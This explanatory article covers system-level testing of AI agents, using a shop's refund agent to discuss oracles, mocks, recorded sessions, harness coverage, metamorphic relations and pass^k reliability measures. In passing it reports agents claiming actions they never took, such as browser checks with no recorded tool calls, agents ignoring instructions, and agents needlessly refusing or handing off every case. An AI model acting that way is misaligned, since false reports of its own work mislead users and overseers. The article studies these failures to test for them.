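# System-level testing of AI agents: input validation, output limits, behaviour drift and graceful failure

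## Why a unit test cannot grade an agent's judgment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out with tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and process claims. Testing an agent, like testing any program, means running it and comparing what it did with what it should have done. For many of an agent's choices, however, nobody can specify a single correct action in advance. In system-level testing, testers run the whole agent and check it against statements they can write beforehand.

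An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model reads and produces text. The harness is the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, parses its replies, runs tools, stores state and enforces rules. The model has no direct access to a database or a bank account. It produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, and the harness runs the function and passes the result back. The recorded sequence of model messages, tool calls and results in one run is called the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

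### The refund agent

An online shop's refund agent, for example, can look up an order, issue a refund, or hand a case over to a person. The shop's rules let it refund up to €200 without a person's approval, and only on an order in the customer's name. The total refunded on an order may never exceed what the customer paid. Code can check all of these rules, but none of them covers what a damaged item is worth. When a customer reports damage, the shop leaves it to the agent's judgment whether to refund the full price, refund part of it or refuse. Judgment here means choosing among actions the rules allow when nobody has written down a fixed answer.

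Developers build agents for work that requires judgment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of a decision that involves nuanced judgment, and advises that a deterministic program may be enough for a workflow that doesn't require it. A shop that could list the right refund for every kind of damage could use a lookup table instead of an agent.

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 works but arrived with a scratched base. The model requests a look-up, and the harness returns the record: a desk lamp, €120 paid, the order in the customer's name, no earlier refunds. The model requests a refund of €50. The harness checks the amount against the rules and pays it, and the model writes a short apology that states the amount.

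A tester can examine the apology, the trajectory or the shop's ledger afterwards, and these may disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that a flight has been booked, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. The agent's words matter too, since the shop may have to honour them. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) recall a Canadian airline that turned out to be liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist.

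### What a unit test does

A unit test runs one small piece of code in isolation on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected output. Kohl and colleagues explain that unit tests usually form the lowest layer of automated testing, followed by tests of how the pieces interact and then tests of the entire system.

The refund agent's harness contains plenty of code that suits this treatment. One function works out how much of an order the shop can still refund:

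```python
def test_remaining_refund():
    assert remaining_refund(paid=120.00, refunded=50.00) == 70.00
```

If the customer paid €120 and has received €50 back, €70 remains. Everyone agrees on that answer and the function returns it every time, so a failing test means somebody has broken the function.

Now suppose that a tester writes a test of the same form for the scratched lamp, and settles on half the price as the fair answer:

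```python
def test_scratched_lamp():
    run = refund_agent("The lamp in order 4417 works, "
                       "but the base arrived scratched.")
    assert run.refunds == [("4417", 60.00)]
```

The agent refunds €50, and the test fails because the tester guessed €60. The agent did nothing wrong, since the shop's own staff would have accepted €45, €50 or €60. A developer who makes the test pass by telling the agent to refund half the price for every scratch has added a rule the shop never wanted. The same test can also pass for a bad reason, for instance when the agent misreads the complaint as one about a missing bulb and happens to refund €60.

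### Several answers are acceptable

An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a result is correct. In the test of `remaining_refund`, the oracle is the number 70. Finding an oracle can be hard, and this oracle problem is much older than language models. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker described programs that nobody can test in the usual way, either because no oracle exists or because working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. People often write such programs because they do not yet have the answer. One remedy she discussed was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates when their outputs differ.

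A pseudo-oracle is of little help in the case of the scratched lamp, because it works best where there is one correct output but nobody knows it. The lamp case has several correct outputs, so if a second agent refunds €60 where this one refunds €50, the difference does not show a fault in either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may lead to different and equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable may depend on the context and on who is asking.

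If the tester widens the expected answer, say to any amount between €40 and €80, the test still fails some reasonable responses. A careful employee might offer a full refund if the customer sends the lamp back, or ask for a photograph first, but the test would fail an agent that did either. If the tester accepts those responses as well, the test will eventually pass an agent that pays €80 for a scratch the photograph does not show. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an incorrect oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, so the oracle needs checking too.

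Both errors are common even in tests that experts have reviewed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, where a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, each examined by at least six engineers. They found material faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an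 import error.

OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because it did not cover the rest. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark was also broken, partly because some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Code suits this kind of testing because a program can be run to see whether it works, but a refund decision cannot be checked that way.

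Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in a benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one. The airline might not have agreed that it was better, but the benchmark's expected answer had not allowed for the possibility.

### Runs, histories and models that change

Even if the shop agreed on one right answer for the lamp, a developer would learn less from a single run than from the test of `remaining_refund`, because a model's output varies between runs on the same input. Huo and colleagues compare this to a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the system. An agent that wrongly refuses the lamp claim one time in five has a four in five chance of passing a single run, and a developer who sees only that pass can't distinguish it from an agent that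 never refuses.

A unit test also needs a fixed input, and a judgment in the middle of a conversation rarely has one. By the time the refund agent settles on an amount, its input includes the records it chose to look up and the customer's answers to questions it chose to ask. Suppose the customer has bought two lamps and the agent opens the wrong order in its first step. Every later step can be sensible given that record, and the refund still goes to the wrong purchase. Huo and colleagues describe how one flawed early step can cascade into errors that surface only at the end of a trajectory, which often exceeds 40 steps when agents fix software issues.

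A tester can get around this by giving the agent a fixed conversation history that ends just before a decision, then testing only the next step. This is a legitimate test of that one decision, but the tester wrote the history. On its own, the agent might have asked different questions and never reached that point.

Developers typically remove variation from a test by replacing the component that causes it with a mock, a stand-in that returns a reply written in advance. With a mocked model, the scratched-lamp test gives the same result every time, but it no longer tests the model. The instruction to refund €60 now comes from the tester. A pass usefully confirms that the harness turns this instruction into a €60 payment, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen €60. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes a hypothetical update that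 passes all its unit tests and then, in production, runs a web search whenever a user says hello.

Finally, an ordinary function stays the same until somebody edits it, so a test result from last month is still valid. An agent's model often runs on another company's servers, and that company may update it. A Red Hat article lists model updates, prompt changes and shifts in the context window (the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once) as events that can silently change which tools an agent calls, with no code change to review. The article gives no figures for how often this happens. A unit test with a mocked model still passes after such a change because the test never included the part that changed.

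### How much of the claim survives

Plain assertions are still useful for testing some judgments, because some have an answer that code can check.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a whole benchmark out of such cases. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test works with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. In one retail task a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both sums. Under the shop's policy these instructions leave one possible outcome, the return of the bottle. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the state that this one action would produce, and whether the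 agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is a product,

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the database is right and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information, and each is 0 otherwise. The agent may word its messages as it likes and look up whatever it likes along the way.

Yao and colleagues worked hard to ensure that each task had only one correct outcome. If an instruction leaves out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer may name a different one from run to run, so two correct runs can end with different databases. To remove such ambiguities, they ran an agent on each instruction, read the trajectory, and rewrote the instruction, repeating the process until they were satisfied. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. Other researchers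 still rely on the benchmark. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking evaluation methods, uses the same 115 retail tasks and comparison of final states. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark for measuring whether agents follow explicit rules, such as refund policies, and how errors build up over a conversation.

The method works by settling the open choices before the test starts. Mei Davis's instructions state her preferences so fully that the agent has to find the answer but has very little to judge. Even so, Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, since an agent might book the return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

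In a sample test in Anthropic's guide, a frustrated customer wants a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation, and leave the ticket resolved and the refund processed. A second model scores its empathy and clarity. The agent can choose any amount within the cap, but by requiring a refund, the test writer has already decided that this customer deserves one, so the test measures whether the agent agrees with that decision.

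To decide when a plain assertion is suitable, a test author can use Anthropic's suggestion that a good task is one on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Two experienced shop employees who see a photograph of a lamp that arrived in pieces will both refund the full €120, so a refusal is an error that a plain assertion will catch. For a lamp with a scratched base, one may refund €40 and the other €70. They may still agree that an outright refusal would be wrong, in which case the tester can assert that the agent doesn't refuse, without checking the amount. Such a test has to run the real model. Red Hat recommends tests of this type, and the simplest in its article sends the message "Hello" to a live agent and asserts that the agent called no tools.

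An assertion on one case, run with the real model, is evidence about that case but only weak evidence about cases nobody has tried. This is true of all software to some degree; Kohl and colleagues repeat an old maxim that testing "can only show the presence of errors, not their absence". But a pass on ordinary code supports more predictions about untested cases. A developer can read in the harness that the code compares an amount with 200, test it at 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01, and expect €150 to behave like €160, because the same line handles both. The model has no comparable line to show which damage claims it will treat alike. Kohl and colleagues also note that models are sensitive to the wording of their prompts, so a good decision about the lamp is weak evidence of what the agent will do about a scratched mirror, or about the same lamp when the customer is angry and the story is longer.

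Adding test cases helps, but nobody can say how many are enough. The usual measures of a test suite count the lines or branches of code it runs, and Huo and colleagues report that no equivalent is widely accepted for an agent's choices of tools or its longer sequences of steps. Familiar cases also lose value as evidence. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. A shop's private test cases are unlikely to appear in anyone's training data, but a developer who rewrites the prompt until all forty saved claims pass has fitted the agent to those claims, so the passes are weaker evidence of how it will handle a new one.

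### Four questions for the whole system

The shop's staff cannot specify the one right refund for the scratched lamp, but they can specify that refunds on that order must never exceed €120, however the agent judges the scratch. This rule is a property, a statement that must hold for every run or between related runs. A property is only a partial oracle, since a run that breaks it is certainly faulty, but a run that satisfies it may still contain a poor decision. However, the tester can check it without knowing the right decision.

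With properties like these, a tester can check four things about the agent as a whole. Input tests check whether the agent declines or asks for clarification when a customer quotes someone else's order or describes damage without saying what was damaged. Limit tests check whether its refunds stay within €200 and within the sum paid, even when a customer splits one claim into several. Drift tests check whether the agent still treats a fixed set of claims as it did last month. Failure tests check whether the agent detects and reports the problem when the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, or pays twice and tells the customer that all is well.

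## Testing the code around the model

The refund agent's model can output any refund amount, so the €200 limit holds only if the harness enforces it. Much of the harness has clearly defined correct behaviour that unit tests can check. The parser turns the model's output into a tool call, and a test can check how it handles an amount written as "50,00" or a missing amount. The wrapper around the payment tool may have to convert euros into cents. Retry logic controls how often a timed-out call is repeated, a turn limit stops an agent that doesn't finish, and permission checks compare each request with the shop's rules.

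Developers at the payments company Block still use traditional unit tests for retry behaviour, turn limits and the validation of tool requests, among other things, according to the company's engineering post *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*. Most of these tests replace the model with a mock, so if one is flaky, the developers know the problem is in their own software.

### A canned reply that asks for €250

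To test the €200 limit, a developer needs the model to ask for too much, and a real model may not do that on demand. A canned model will:

```python
def test_blocks_refund_over_limit():
    shop = FakeShop(order="4502", customer="c81", paid=300.00)
    model = CannedModel([
        tool_call("issue_refund", order="4502", amount=250.00),
        text("A colleague needs to approve this amount."),
    ])
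    run = run_agent(model, shop, customer="c81",
                    message="The table in order 4502 is cracked.")

    assert shop.payments == []
    assert run.tool_results[0].error == "over_limit"
```

The order cost €300 and belongs to the customer who is writing, so only the €200 limit can stop this refund. The harness builds its usual prompt and sends it to the canned model, which returns a request to refund €250 regardless of the prompt. The harness parses the request, finds the refund tool and compares the amount with the limit. It should then send an error back to the model without calling the payment service. The canned model returns its second reply, a sentence for the customer, and the run ends.

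The first assertion checks that the fake shop has paid nothing. This is weak evidence on its own, because the shop would also have paid nothing if the parser had failed to read the request. The second assertion therefore checks that the harness blocked the refund for the right reason. The developer also needs a test in which the model outputs a request for a €150 refund and the shop pays it, because a harness that blocked every refund would pass the first test.

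A pass shows that the harness blocks this request, whatever might lead a real model to make it. Because the model is mocked, the test doesn't show what a real one would do. For example, after the refusal, a real model might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Traces, mocks and recordings

The second assertion depends on a record of what happened during the run. Kohl and colleagues build such records with OpenTelemetry, a widely used framework for logging what software does. One trace covers one user message and the agent's response to it. Each significant operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, gets an entry in the trace called a span, which contains its name, start and end times and other details. A shared conversation number links the traces of a longer exchange. A test can search the spans and assert, for example, that the agent looked up the order before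 it requested the refund.

A trace misses whatever the harness doesn't record. If the payment service pays twice after a single request, the trace shows only the one request, and the tester has to check the shop's ledger to find the second payment. Developers also underuse traces. Huo and colleagues observe that the products that display traces are usually separate from the test suite, so checks that developers make by eye while debugging rarely become automatic.

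A mock is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the thing it replaces. Some model providers send a tool's arguments as text that the harness has to decode. If the canned reply in the test above supplies 250.00 as a number, the test skips the decoding step and passes even when that step is broken. Developers also have to check for this when a language model writes their mocks. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) separately evaluates whether tests that use such mocks run and pass, and whether the mocks behave like those in a reference test.

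Recording a real model's responses avoids some of this guesswork. Block's developers wrap the model in a test component with two modes. In recording mode, it calls the real model and saves each request and response to a file, under a key computed from the input messages. In playback mode, it skips the model and returns the saved response whenever the input messages match. The developers also record all traffic to and from external tool servers and replay it later. Their tests check the sequence of tool calls, not the exact wording.

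A recording preserves what the model did on one day. Block acknowledges that a recorded session won't reflect later improvements in the model, and the same must be true if the model gets worse or a tool server changes its format. Since playback looks for matching input, a developer who rewords the refund agent's instructions will probably have to record again. When the test replays the model as well as the tools, an assertion that the agent first looked up the order tests only the harness, as it would with a mock.

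### Ordering tests by uncertainty

Developers usually picture the layers of automated testing as a pyramid, with fewer tests in the higher layers, where tests are slower and more expensive. Block also uses a pyramid but orders its four layers by how much uncertainty the developers will tolerate.

The bottom layer consists of unit tests that use canned replies and must give the same result every time. The second layer uses recorded sessions. In the third, developers run benchmarks several times with a real model and measure how often the agent completes the task. They count a fall in the success rate as a regression, rather than a change in one output. The top layer covers work that has no exact answer, such as summaries. A second language model scores the result three times against written criteria, and the majority decides. If all three scores differ, there is a fourth round.

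Only the lower, deterministic layers run automatically on each code change. Block considers tests with a live model too expensive, too slow and too flaky for that, so developers run the benchmarks on demand. Block's automatic checks would therefore exclude Red Hat's test that sends "Hello" to a live agent. As a result, a change in how the agent treats customers can go unnoticed until somebody runs the benchmarks. Block's post describes one team's practice and gives no figures on how many faults each layer catches.

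### How much of the harness developers test

Many projects are weak even at the base of the testing pyramid. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) found that 157 open-source agent projects had only partial protection against high-risk actions. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and several later studies mainly described the kinds of tests that developers write. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much of the harness those tests exercise in ten popular open-source agents.

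They concentrated on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output. If H is the set of statements in the harness and S is the set of statements that call the model, this part is

LDH = { h in H : h depends, directly or through other statements, on some s in S }.

LDH stands for LLM-dependent harness code. In the refund agent, LDH includes the line that reads the amount from the model's request, because it uses a value the model produced. It also includes a line that runs only when that amount exceeds €200, but not the code that loads the shop's password for the payment service. On average across the ten projects, LDH made up 22.35% of the lines but 31.71% of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at a decision.

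Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once during the tests, and branch coverage is the same share for branches. Suppose the refund limit looks like this:

```python
if amount > 200:
    return blocked("over_limit")
return pay(order, amount)
```

The €250 test runs two of the three lines and one of the two branches. Adding the €150 test brings both figures to 100%. But if somebody changes `>` to `>=` by mistake, the harness will block a refund of exactly €200, which the shop allows, and both tests will still pass.

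Mutation testing measures how often tests miss such errors. A tool makes many small deliberate changes to the code, each producing a faulty version called a mutant, and reruns the tests on every one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant, and

mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants.

The mutant with `>=` survives until a developer adds a test at exactly €200.

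Xiong and colleagues found that the projects' own tests covered on average 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in the model-dependent code, with a mutation score of 33.60%. The tests never reached 38.36% of the mutants. They ran another 25.92% without detecting them, so more coverage alone would not have caught those mutants.

| Project | Use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
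|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
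| PR-Agent | Code review | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |

The averages give each project equal weight, and the projects vary very widely. To explain the variation, Xiong and colleagues compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw. Developers in both projects use mocks heavily. Kimi Code's developers also maintain shared helpers that build model replies with all the required fields, script whole sequences of replies and imitate the servers that the agent talks to. OpenClaw's mocks are more ad hoc, so developers have to assemble the right callbacks, data and state each time they want to reach code deep in the harness. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two projects, and OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code.

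The researchers also took a random sample of 700 decision points in the model-dependent code. Tests exercised every outcome for 25.57% of them and no outcome for 49.86%. Rules that allow or forbid an action, like the refund limit, had the best coverage, with 15 of 30 fully covered, perhaps partly because a test can easily replace the rule with a mock that returns "allowed" or "forbidden". Such a test covers the decision point, but it would still pass if the real rule mistakenly compared the amount with 2,000. Only 9 of 51 decisions about recovering from errors were fully covered.

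Tests for security, performance, resilience and similar requirements are also scarce. Huo and colleagues report that these make up roughly 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects, and most of them concern security. The figure comes from *Tangent: An Empirical Study of Testing Practices for LLM-Based Agent Applications* (2026), which shares an author with their article.

### Generating the missing tests

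Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write the missing tests. It finds model-dependent code that existing tests don't reach, prompts the model for a test that would reach it, and repeats. General-purpose test generators work in a similar way, but they often fail on a harness because the code under test requires input in a particular form. A refund request, for instance, may have to carry an order number, refer to an earlier look-up and arrive in the provider's format. HarnessTester instructs the model to meet these requirements, which Xiong and colleagues call contracts, and gives it a tool for retrieving the definition of any class or function it needs to build a valid input.

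One experiment used 250 bugs that developers of the ten agents had already fixed and that no test had exposed at the time. HarnessTester received the location of each bug but not its description or fix. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one, and a person confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 bugs, and the best general-purpose generators found 2. Without its support for contracts, HarnessTester found 15, which is good evidence that valid inputs account for much of the difference. Even with that support, it missed 207 bugs (83%) whose locations it had been given.

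Seven more of its tests met the fail-then-pass condition but were false alarms. One left out a required field and then checked that the harness handled the omission in a way nobody had promised. A generated test contains the model's guess about what the code should do, so a failure may mean the guess is wrong.

The team next ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase, and inspected every failure by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. They could report only 77 of these 88, because the other 11 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers had confirmed 69 of the 77 by the time the team submitted the paper. Xiong and colleagues don't say how many failures they rejected during the inspection, which another team would need to know to estimate the work involved.

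One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which is meant to remove passwords and other secrets from the history it saves. The code removed secrets from plain text and simple lists, but not from lists inside other lists. HarnessTester built a valid action with a made-up secret in a nested list, saved the history and found the secret still readable in the file. The bug did not involve the model's judgment, and an ordinary assertion was enough to detect it.

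### Bugs that need a particular reply

Some harness bugs appear only when the model replies in a certain way. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,037 well-discussed issue reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. It classes 255 of them (8.4%) as bugs of this kind. In one, the model called a CrewAI tool without naming the coworker to ask. The harness filled in an empty value, and the user received a raw Python error.

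The same mistake by a model can have different consequences, depending on the harness. When a model supplied an unexpected argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases ended in a loop of failed retries. Developers can address such bugs in code, for example by validating arguments before running a tool. Chen and colleagues recommend that a test preserve the reply that triggered the bug, so that developers can check a repair without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake. For the refund agent, a developer would save a real reply that lacked an order number and use it as the canned reply in a new test.

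Canned replies help less with the largest group, the 108 of 255 cases in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result with no warning. Of these, 54 arose because the model ignored an instruction but still produced output the harness could process. In another 18, the model claimed something that had not happened. One Codex user read a detailed account of checks the agent had supposedly made in a browser, but the harness had no record of the tool calls.

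A developer can catch some false claims by comparing the agent's messages with the trace, and can test that comparison with a canned reply that announces a refund but contains no tool call. An ignored instruction is harder to catch. The shop's prompt might require the model to request a photograph before paying for a scratch. If the model skips that step and requests a €50 payment, the payment request is still well formed and within every limit. The harness will pay unless somebody has also written the photograph rule into it. A developer can find out how often this happens only by running the real model many times.

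## Testing properties over repeated runs

A tester who runs the real model many times has many trajectories but still no list of correct refunds to compare them with. The tester can check properties instead. Some apply to a single run, such as the €120 ceiling on order 4417, or the requirement that the ledger show a payment of the same amount as any refund the agent announces in its message.

Other properties connect two or more runs. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a result should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. T. Y. Chen introduced testing with these relations in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x. If a program returns clearly different values for 1.234 and π − 1.234, it has a fault.

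A tester could write three such relations for the refund agent:

- Rewording a claim must not change the decision.
- Changing the customer's name must not change the decision.
- Raising the amount due above €200 must turn a refund into a handover to a person.

These relations only work if the tester changes nothing else that matters. "The base arrived scratched" can become "theres a scratch on the base", but not "the base is damaged", which could mean something worse. A new name has to go into the order record as well as the message, because the agent should refuse a refund on an order in someone else's name. The third relation needs a claim that clearly deserves a full refund, such as the lamp that arrived in pieces. After the agent refunds the full €120, the tester raises the price to €320 and runs the claim again. The harness will block a €320 refund, but the model might still break the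 relation without exceeding any limit, by paying the customer €200 and closing the case.

An agent can satisfy relations like these and still be wrong. If it refuses every claim about a scratch, changing the wording or the name won't change its decision. An agent that hands every case to a person satisfies all three relations but saves the shop no work. Consistency shows only that irrelevant details don't affect the decision, so the tester still needs some claims with known answers to check whether the decision is right.

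A single pair of runs can also mislead. Suppose the agent refunds the scratched lamp in 80% of runs, however the customer words the claim. The chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so about a third of pairs would appear to break the first relation. The tester therefore has to compare rates. If the agent refunds the lamp in 27 of 30 runs with one wording and 21 of 30 with another, the gap is 20 percentage points and its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 10 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. If the agent grants about 90% of claims, a tester needs around 1,800 runs per name to detect a two-point difference between two names at the same standard of evidence.

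### Why runs differ at temperature zero

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so every run on the same input should produce the same output.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists several reasons why an agent can behave differently when it is run again on the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits of the sum. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the chips may not add numbers in the same order each time.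 When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model selects, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. If the token is part of a tool's name, the agent calls a different tool and gets a different result, so the two runs diverge.

Testers can't always set the temperature to zero either. The study's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, didn't offer users that setting, so the researchers ran them with the providers' defaults. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's messages can also vary.

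### Succeeding on every attempt

A shop receives the same kind of claim again and again, and it wants the agent to get every one right. Yao and colleagues used a measure called pass^k in τ-bench, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. If eight customers submit the same claim, the agent will probably mishandle at least one. To reach a pass^8 of 90%, it would have to succeed in about 98.7% of runs.

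The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%. This measure suits a programmer who can generate eight fixes and keep one that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, which can't make eight payments and then choose one.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes,

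C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester then averages this over all tasks. With ten runs and nine successes, there are 45 groups of eight, of which nine leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. That seems low beside the 43% above, but with ten successes out of ten the estimate would have been 100%. Over many repetitions these high and low values average out to the true one. A pass^8 estimate from ten runs of a single claim is therefore very unsteady, and the tester needs more runs, more claims or both.

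Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of claim, and another always succeeds on nine kinds out of ten and always fails on the tenth, both are right in 90% of runs, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. With the second agent, the shop can also send the tenth kind of claim to its staff, whereas the first agent could fail on any kind.

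All of these figures depend on what counts as a success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They count a case as a success if the system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case over to a person. That is sensible for a doubtful refund, but an agent that hands over every case would score 100% under this rule, so the shop should report the handover rate next to pass^k.

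### What 300 clean runs rule out

The shop's prompt requires a photograph before the agent pays for a scratch. Suppose a tester completes 300 independent runs and the agent asks for the photograph every time. The true violation rate may still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − r)^300, and the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that solves

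(1 − r)^300 = 0.05.

The solution is r = 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same bound. If the shop handles 10,000 such claims a month, a 1% rate means 100 payments without a photograph. The tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single violation in the original 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the 300 runs are a fair sample of the claims the shop will receive. If they are 300 repeats of the scratched-lamp claim, the 1% bound applies only to that claim. The agent might skip the photograph every time a customer mentions a birthday present, and repeating the lamp claim would never reveal this.

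The same problem affects a measured success rate. If a tester runs T tasks K times each, the standard error of the average success rate is

SE = √( B/T + W/(T × K) ),

where B measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks and W measures how much individual runs vary within a task. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs overall, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05, and the tester can afford 300 runs:

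| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 100 | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 300 | 20.0 points |

If a tester needs only the average failure rate, running 300 different claims once each is the best choice. But one run per claim can't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain claims from one that sometimes fails on all of them. A tester who also wants to measure how consistent the agent is on each claim should run many claims a few times each.

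### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, applies repeated runs to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers looked at how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and settled on four dimensions with twelve measures:

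| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it will succeed? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
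| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity |

They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks are questions with short factual answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench scores an agent by the final state of the database. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton researchers used only the other 26. The errors, described on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, include answer keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids and tasks set on dates already past.

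According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In separate runs they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

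If p_t is the share of successful runs on task t, outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks of

(2p_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier preprint used a faulty formula, which took the ratio of two versions of the variance that differed by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the score, 1 minus this ratio, was negative and was rounded up to 0. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are not comparable with current ones.

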